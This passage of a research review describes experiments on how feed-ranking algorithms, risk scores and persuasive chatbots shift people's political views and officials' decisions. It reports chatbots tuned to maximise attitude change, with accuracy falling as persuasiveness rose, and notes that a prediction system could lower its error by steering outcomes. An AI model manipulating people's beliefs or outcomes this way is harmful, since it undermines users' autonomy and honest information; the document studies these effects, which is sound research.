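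The project also depended on Meta's cooperation, though the company could not block publication and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as its rapporteur, judged the studies rigorous. Iyer recounts that Wagner also said Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the chronological-feed experiment at Meta, researchers could only switch users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could also switch users the other way, because X let its users choose between the two feeds in 2023. They recruited participants through the polling company YouGov, without X's help, and 4,965 people completed the seven-week study. About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

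The researchers randomly assigned everyone to the chronological or the algorithmic feed, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one.

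The table gives the intention-to-treat effects in SD. For the four measures of political opinion, a positive number means a more conservative answer.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
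| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All questions on policy and current news combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of the outcomes. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed.

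People changed their views on current issues and their ranking of policy problems such as inflation and immigration, but their party loyalties stayed the same. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed to learn how the algorithm changed the content. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The largest political difference was in who was posting. News organizations supplied 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27.3% and 21.5%.

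Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022, so his ownership may not explain the conservative tilt. Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside researcher who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), regards the change in opinion as a by-product. In his view, the algorithm promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in the United States in 2023 was often conservative content.

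### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Suppose Ana's algorithmic feed introduces her to an activist who campaigns against the congestion charge, and she starts following him. If she later switches to the chronological feed, the algorithm will still affect what she sees, because that feed shows her everything from the accounts she follows, including the activist's.

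The data fit this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The researchers also worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain, given the accounts they now followed, and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts for those who had used the algorithm. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

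The same process could explain the null result at Meta, where participants who switched to a chronological feed kept the friends, pages and groups they had gathered under the algorithm. It would also help explain why leaving a platform altogether sometimes has political effects in experiments. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization.

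The raw figures are also roughly what we would expect if seven weeks were enough to produce most of the effect of X's algorithm and the effect then persisted. Among long-standing users of the algorithm who stayed on it, 23.4% called the investigations into Trump unacceptable. Among people who had newly switched it on, the figure ended up at 25.2%, although they came from the less conservative group.

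But the researchers did not randomly assign people's original feeds. The positive result comes from about 1,200 people who had already left X's default algorithmic feed. They were somewhat older than the other participants, more likely to be white and to have been to college, and more interested in hard news. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who leave an algorithmic feed may value control over what they read, and may react to the algorithm differently from people who never thought about leaving.

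Random assignment provides fairly strong evidence that the algorithm caused the shift in people like these 1,200. The evidence is weaker that it once did the same to the much larger group who had never left the default. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.04 to 0.21 SD for the combined index. The evidence on followed accounts comes from an even smaller group, because only some participants shared their account names.

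X's feed was also far more political than Facebook's. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, so a change in ranking could affect much more of the political content people saw. This is another reason experiments on the two platforms might give different results even if people respond to political posts the same way on both.

### Changing one kind of content at a time

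Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, including the topics, the sources and how long people spend on it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how much political hostility people saw. Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans who used X, installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed before it appeared.

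A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension did not change the feeds for the first three days.

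In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants then rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the other, the extension added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, and ratings of the opposing party fell by 2.48 degrees. The two changes had opposite effects of similar size, which makes it less likely that either was a fluke, although each confidence interval only narrowly excludes zero.

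Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, and seeing more had the opposite effect. These effects on mood did not appear in the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test so far, which lasted six months around the 2024 presidential election. They tried five ranking algorithms on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. The algorithms came from a competition to design better ones. One promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts, and a second did the same while demoting insults and outrage. A third favoured posts that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth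 replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both sides, and a fifth added news from reputable outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party lower. Two of the algorithms had statistically significant effects individually: the one that also demoted outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD).

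Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance, and only three of them changed significantly. They detected no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially those who received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so making a feed less divisive does not always reduce engagement.

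Unlike these experiments, Nyhan and colleagues' did not reduce affective polarization. A likely reason is that they sorted posts by the poster's politics rather than by content. Someone who sees fewer posts from her own side may still see plenty of contempt for the other. The treatment reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts. But the extra news in Stray and colleagues' experiment worked about as well as demoting outrage, so removing hostility can't be the only way to get an effect.

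### What small effects mean

An effect of 0.12 SD is hardly visible in one person. If answers follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, and an effect of 0.027 SD would move them to the 51st. Ana's own answers probably vary by more than this from week to week.

Another way to judge these effects is to count how many people change sides on a question. On X, 5.5 more people in every hundred called the investigations into Trump unacceptable after switching the algorithm on. Belén Laspra, another researcher who commented in Science Media Centre Spain, estimates that 54 to 55 million Americans use X. We can't simply apply the 5.5% to all of them, because it comes from active users who had earlier opted out of the algorithm. But a feed can have political consequences even if it changes few people's minds. If 49.5% of voters support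 the congestion charge, winning over one more voter in every hundred is enough to pass it.

Researchers often express changes in affective polarization as years of the national trend. Stray and colleagues put that trend at about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years. Piccardi and colleagues describe their effect as equivalent to about three years. These comparisons make small changes easier to grasp, but they suggest more precision than the data have. The confidence interval for Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, or from a few months to nearly six years of the trend. They also measured only feelings towards the other party, not towards people's own.

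The national trend has also lasted for decades, while nobody knows how long the experimental effects would last. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants the day after their study ended, and Stray and colleagues surveyed participants while the new algorithms were still running. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could run a better algorithm indefinitely. They say the usual attempts to reduce polarization shift the feeling thermometer by 5.4 degrees on average, but are mostly single sessions that are hard to repeat for millions of people.

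Changing the feed for everyone could have a larger effect than changing it for a few thousand volunteers. In the Meta experiment, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for so few people, but they might if a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage. Stray and colleagues also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

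In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate such collective effects by simulation. They fitted a model to Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, with separate parts for what users saw and what they chose to retweet. When they simulated a chronological feed for everyone, users spread their attention over more accounts and the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlapped more, effects that an experiment on scattered individuals could not have detected.

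The simulation holds fixed what politicians and news outlets post, so it leaves out the change in their incentives that Stray and colleagues expect. It also tracks retweets rather than opinions, and people might share from a wider range of sources without changing what they think.

### Whether users choose the content themselves

Some researchers object that these experiments overstate the algorithm's influence, because people mostly see what they have asked for. Facebook users choose their friends, pages and groups. YouTube viewers often reach extreme channels through links from other sites or their own subscriptions, according to studies reviewed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Critics had long suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to these channels step by step.

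Experiments and audits of other systems have had similar results. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which software shows people more and more of one side. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with YouTube videos and found that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues warn that people in experiments like this one, which use a simulated platform, may behave differently than they would on a real one. Results from short-term exposure are also weak evidence about Russell's example, in which the change takes months.

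The Facebook data contain direct evidence of self-selection. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources, participants became more likely to comment on or share the ones they still saw, and less likely to respond to any given post from the other side. In another of the Meta studies, which Iyer summarizes, researchers compared the political news that 208 million users could have seen, what they saw, and what they responded to. Liberals and conservatives had less news in common at each successive stage. Part of the separation therefore came from how posts were selected for the feed, and part from how people responded to them.

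Choice and algorithm are hard to separate because the algorithm influences the choices. On X, people in both groups chose whom to follow, but those with the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists. Someone looking at their accounts a year later could correctly conclude that they saw conservative posts because they had chosen to, but would miss how they came across the activists.

An algorithm may also give people what they click on without giving them what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, saying how each one made them feel, how hostile it was to the other side, and whether they wanted to see more like it.

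The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD). Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD each), and reading them made people feel worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). The chronological tweets came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, so that choice alone can't explain the difference. But these are immediate reactions to single tweets and may not last.

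Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked, which suggests that it was not supplying angry tweets they liked but had no way of asking for. Milli and colleagues then assembled a third selection for each participant from the tweets that person had rated most worth seeing. It contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility to the other side than the algorithm's selection. At least for politics on Twitter, then, much of the hostility in the feed came from ranking by engagement and not from what users said they wanted.

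Milli and colleagues found signs that ranking by stated preference would show people more posts they already agreed with. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, reducing such posts made no measurable difference to polarization, so this drawback might be acceptable in exchange for less hostility. But nobody in Milli and colleagues' study used the third selection as their actual feed, and its effect on people's views over several months remains unknown.

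## How risk scores change what decision-makers weigh

Unlike a feed, which influences the person who reads it, a decision system can influence how one person treats another. It often produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely an unwanted event is, such as a defendant missing a court date.

A risk score covers only part of what an official has to decide. A judge who releases or detains someone before trial must protect the public, make sure the defendant returns to court, and respect the liberty of a person who has not been convicted. A score can help the judge estimate how likely the defendant is to disappear or be arrested again, but it cannot help the judge decide how much risk is worth accepting for the sake of someone's freedom.

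Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, divide a decision into estimating the risk and weighing it against everything else. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing the weighing. If it changes the weighing too, the score will change how officials treat people even when it doesn't change their estimates of the risk. Ana's view of the congestion charge could likewise change because she learned something about traffic or because she came to care more about clean air.

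### Separating the estimate from the weight

Earlier experiments could not show whether risk scores make people care more about risk or only change their estimates of it. Green and Chen cite one in which a risk score led 83 law students to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In another, with 340 judges, a score made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a better-off one.

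Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans, meant for people on low incomes who can't get affordable bank loans. The researchers built a scoring model for each setting from records of about 47,000 defendants and 45,000 loans. The models gave risk as a percentage and did not recommend a decision.

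Half the participants in each setting, chosen at random, saw the scores. Three-quarters of participants, also chosen at random, decided 30 cases each, and the rest estimated the risk in 40 cases each. Green and Chen did not ask anyone to do both, because estimating risk would have drawn people's attention to it even without a score. To approximate how risky the deciders thought each case was, they averaged the estimates of people who had seen the same information. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same level of estimated risk.

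| Estimated risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

The score made people more cautious about loans at every level of risk. When they judged defendants, it made them more sensitive to differences in risk, so they detained fewer low-risk defendants and more high-risk ones. Green and Chen don't know why the effects differed. They suggest that people already think about risk when deciding on detention and the score reinforced this, whereas it led people deciding on loans to start worrying about risk.

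### One applicant, two decisions

Suppose Ana applies for one of these loans to insulate her house, and people put her risk of default at 30% whether or not they see a score. Green and Chen's statistical model works with the log-odds of rejection, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of rejection divided by the chance of approval. If r is the estimated risk in tens of percentage points, the fitted equations are:

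- without the score, log-odds = −4.15 + 0.60r
- with the score, log-odds = −3.41 + 0.65r

For Ana, r = 3. The score raises her log-odds of rejection from −2.35 to −1.46, which more than doubles her chance of rejection, from 8.7% to 18.8%, even though nobody thinks she is more likely to default.

The score can raise an applicant's chance of rejection even when it makes her look safer. If people would put Ana's risk at 40% without the score, her chance of rejection would be 14.7%. If the score lowers their estimate to 30%, that change alone would cut her chance of rejection to 8.7%, but the extra caution the score causes raises it to 18.8%.

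Across the whole loan experiment, seeing the scores lowered the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. In Green and Chen's simulation of decisions on 4,231 other applicants, better estimates alone cut the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%. Adding the change in how people weighed risk brought it to 23.2%, 8.3 percentage points higher.

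### Race, and what participants noticed

A similar simulation with 4,375 defendants gave a more mixed result. Giving more weight to risk reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Black defendants in the data had higher recorded rates of rearrest and missed court dates, which Green and Chen attribute to past and present discrimination, so the change helped them less. It also made decisions match defendants' later behaviour slightly better, so whether it was an improvement overall depends on how much importance one gives to the wider gap.

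Participants seem not to have noticed these effects. Those who had seen the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. Green and Chen also asked participants to divide 100 points among the factors an official should consider. In the loan setting, people without the score gave 41.0 points to the applicant's likelihood of repaying, and people with it gave 39.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

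So the priorities implied by their decisions changed, though their stated priorities stayed the same. In Rahman and colleagues' terms, the score seems to have affected the priorities active during a judgement rather than people's lasting values. If officials reacted the same way, a public policy would shift without any legislator having voted for the change. Whether an unnoticed change can still count as a human choice is a separate question.

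### How solid the laboratory result is

Participants who saw the score reported no more confidence than the others, so it seems unlikely that the score only made people surer of their estimates. Acting more firmly on those estimates could explain the detention results, but not the loan results, where rejections rose even for applicants with an estimated risk of zero.

A more serious worry is that nobody measured the deciders' own estimates of risk. The people making estimates could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy, and the deciders could not, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the scores. If they had ignored the scores entirely, they would have rejected about as many applicants as before. Their unchanged behaviour would then have looked like extra caution, because the analysis used the other group's new, lower estimates in place of their own.

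Green and Chen reply that almost half the applicants whose estimated risk fell were rejected more often when deciders saw the score. To explain this, the objection would require the score to push the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. But random variation would also produce a nearly even split if deciders took little notice of the score. They did take some notice, because rejections fell more for applicants whose estimated risk fell more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that better estimates don't translate directly into decisions, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the change in how deciders weigh risk, especially with loans.

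### Scores in a child welfare office

The participants were also amateurs spending about 19 minutes on an online task, whereas professionals have training, colleagues, and habits formed over many cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied professionals at work in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, using transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely officials were to remove the child from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance.

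Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and moved on to the next report. They found mid-range scores of little use. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which could have helped them set a threshold, but they talked only about the score itself.

When a score contradicted the decision-makers' judgment, they usually attributed the disagreement to the software. The model used past records but not the current report, so they argued that it exaggerated old troubles or missed new ones, such as a recent divorce. In one case they declined to investigate despite a score of 19, because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already looked into them. Across the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions.

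Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned not to investigate, saw a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other), and decided that someone should look further. A larger randomized trial in the same county, which they cite, found a similar pattern. Caseworkers who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to investigate low-risk ones. We would expect this if scores made people more afraid of missing a child in danger, but it could also mean that high scores simply informed them about the risk.

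When people saw the score may partly explain why the caseworkers differed from the laboratory participants. Green and Chen's participants saw it together with the case. The caseworkers were told to agree on a view before opening it, so by then they had a position to defend. Green and Chen mention an earlier experiment of their own, in which people who made a prediction before seeing the software's became slightly more accurate and fair. It may also matter that the Colorado transcripts date from soon after the tool's launch, when staff knew little about how it worked, and that the teams knew researchers were recording them.

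Evidence from a second county is less clear. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical fault limited display of the score to morning meetings. They report that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families but did not affect those of high-risk families, and that access mattered less over time. This is roughly the opposite of the Colorado pattern. But because of unreliable timestamps, they could not tell morning from afternoon meetings before the launch, or check whether the two already differed. Vaithianathan works at the research centre that helped develop the Colorado tool.

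Risk scores can also have good effects. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomized trial by Grimon and Mills in which a similar tool reduced injuries to children and narrowed racial and economic gaps in who faced intervention. So not every risk score produces the wider racial gap found in Green and Chen's simulation.

### Judges and the fear of blame

Judges resemble the caseworkers in some ways. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts. One judge found very high or very low scores most useful and doubted that middling ones helped. Another routinely dismissed high scores that reflected an old criminal record, as with a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack. This judge also overrode low scores, and Esthappan watched her detain a low-scoring defendant who had carried a gun with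 an extended magazine.

These judges also used scores to justify their decisions to others. If a released defendant hurts someone, the judge may end up in the newspaper, but hardly anyone hears about a person who was kept in jail needlessly. One judge admitted to citing the score when a victim wanted a defendant locked up and the judge did not. Others announced at the start of hearings that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then said "despite" the score when they departed from it. Interviews can show how judges explain their decisions, but not how they would have decided without a score.

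Judges in Kentucky already had access to risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail (a sum a defendant must put up to leave jail) for defendants at low or moderate risk. The state did not change how it calculated risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the state introduced no such recommendation, before and after the change.

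The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring, and this might explain part of the change. Albright adjusted for this, estimating that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. For defendants just below the high-risk threshold, the recommendation itself made judges 30–40% more likely to choose the lenient option.

As with Ana's loan, the prediction stayed the same and the decision changed, but this case is real and the change favoured the defendant. Albright also explains it differently. A judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame for a mistake, and so has less to lose by making one. On this account, the recommendation changed how much judges had to worry about being blamed, but not necessarily how much they cared about liberty or safety.

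Elections also seem to affect how judges weigh risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct rates hardly changed.

Professional habits protect officials from simply deferring to a score, but they don't ensure that officials' overrides are good decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Officials can also act differently on the same prediction when it comes with a recommendation or when an election is approaching. It is still unknown whether a score without a recommendation makes professionals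 give more weight to risk, as it seems to have done with the amateurs Green and Chen studied. To find out, researchers would need to know how risky officials thought each case was, which courts and agencies do not record.

### Keeping a system's errors

In all these studies, people made decisions with a system's output available. The system's influence would reach further if it also affected decisions they later made without that output.

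Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants diagnosed it by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of tissue. Some also saw advice from a supposed AI, which was right about 50 of the 60 images. It was wrong about the other ten, which had a 40/60 mix of colours. These were harder than the rest, but most people could judge them correctly by looking.

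In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who received the AI's advice misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten images, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't. In the second, with 199 participants, the advice stopped after 60 images and everyone classified 25 more without it. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its characteristic error.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a task with less obvious answers. Participants saw twelve faces at once and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy overall. In each of 300 rounds, they answered, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They did so in about a third of the rounds where the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their own bias also grew. Because they answered before seeing the AI's answer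 in each round, this design can detect bias that people have learned as well as their willingness to defer to the AI.

Warning people about AI errors helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time picked up less of its bias than people told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors also worked, but people who had both the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

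Participants in these experiments picked up a faulty way of reading images from the AI, which is closer to acquiring a belief than a value. The tissue task had a correct answer, unlike the decision whether to risk public money on a poor applicant. Green and Chen did not test whether their participants stayed cautious once the scores were gone. Professionals may be able to absorb a system's criteria. In a case study by Kwong and colleagues, described by Vicente and Matute, clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions changed how they made decisions without meaning to, perhaps because they had intuitively worked out what the model relied on.

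### Predictions that change what they predict

Once officials act on a score, they may also change the outcome it was meant to predict. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues called this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper of that name. Ordinary training assumes that a model has no effect on the data. They instead write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people use a model θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the penalty the model incurs on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

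θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

In an invented child welfare example, officials without risk scores would remove 10% of a certain group of children from home. With scores, caseworkers look harder at families rated high and so find more grounds for removal, which makes the removal rate 0.10 + 0.5p, where p is the predicted chance of removal. A model trained on the old records predicts 10%, and once caseworkers use it, the rate rises to 15%. After engineers retrain it on the new records, it predicts 15% and the rate rises to 17.5%. With repeated retraining, the rate approaches 20%, where prediction and outcome agree. An auditor would then find the model perfectly calibrated, even though half of the removals would not have happened without it.

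Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles in this way if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the penalty function meets certain mathematical conditions. In this example, each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk. If it added more than one point, the predictions would keep rising.

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. The stable model's average squared error is 0.16. A model that always predicted zero would understate the risk, but removals would stay at 10% and its average squared error would be only 0.10, because there would be fewer removals for it to miss. A system that took its own effects into account could therefore reduce its error by making outcomes easier to predict, as in Russell's example of the news feed.

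Real child welfare scores can have this problem because officials themselves decide whether to remove a child from home. In Haim and Vaithianathan's data, officials removed 0.36% of children within 75 days when the team had consulted the score, compared with 0.13% when it had not. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the score may have directed attention to the most serious cases. It may also have led officials to remove children they would otherwise have left at home. The figures can't show whether the score had either effect, because teams chose when to consult it and may have done so more often in worrying cases.

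In court, acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. If a judge detains a defendant as high-risk, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a court date. Green and Chen could therefore train their model only on the records of defendants whom judges had released.

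## How far chatbots change political and factual beliefs

A chatbot can argue a case and answer objections for as long as the other person is willing to continue, whereas feeds influence people by selecting what they read, and risk scores by giving them a number. Researchers have measured how far a chatbot's arguments change people's attitudes to policies and beliefs about facts, mostly by paying participants to talk with one.

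### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with a chatbot that the researchers have instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A comparison group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in points on the scale.

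*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, with 76,977 UK adults, 707 political issues and 17 language models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and their average effect on attitudes was 9.4 points. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o changed attitudes 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

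When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A survey taken straight after the conversation therefore overstates the lasting change.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

People have worried that chatbots will become more persuasive as they grow larger or learn more about each user. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these two changes with several others. The table shows how many points each change added to the effect of a conversation.

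| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer later training for GPT-4o (March 2025 version against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructing the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
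| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

In "later training", developers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further on chosen examples and feedback. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Size reliably predicted persuasiveness among models that the researchers had given the same later training, but not among those that companies had trained further by their own methods.

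The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. So an organization doesn't need one of the largest models to persuade people. Changing the user was the objective here, rather than only a means to more clicks as in Russell's example.

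Personalization made little difference, adding no more than one point in any version. In some versions, the researchers gave the chatbot only the participant's starting view and the reasons for it. In others, they also trained it on details such as age and party.

The researchers also tried eight rhetorical strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. This suggests that the chatbots mainly changed what people believed about the policies, as when the video convinced Ana that the congestion charge would probably work. But the participants only rated their agreement with each policy, so the experiments can't show whether the chatbots changed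 their beliefs or how much weight they gave to different outcomes.

A language model with web search checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims and rated 81% as accurate. Claims tended to be less accurate where the chatbots were more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

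However, the false claims did not seem to explain why people were persuaded. Instructing one model to make up information led it to make more inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

Not every model becomes more persuasive when instructed to give many facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to several newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 raised the share of people taking the side it argued for by 17.1 percentage points without the instruction and by 12.7 points with it. The instruction made little difference to the other three models. Estimates of how much AI can change people's views therefore depend on which model the researchers used and how they instructed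 it.

### Chatbots and human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that language models were, on average, about as persuasive as humans. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), measured with Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. Because this figure compares models with humans, a value near zero does not mean that the models had almost no effect on their readers.

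About three-quarters of the variation around the average reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Most of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and several used GPT-3, a model from 2020. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, topic and format together, the models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few to support such an analysis.

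Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and newer models have since done much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems compete with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had. The AI systems beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn large bonuses.

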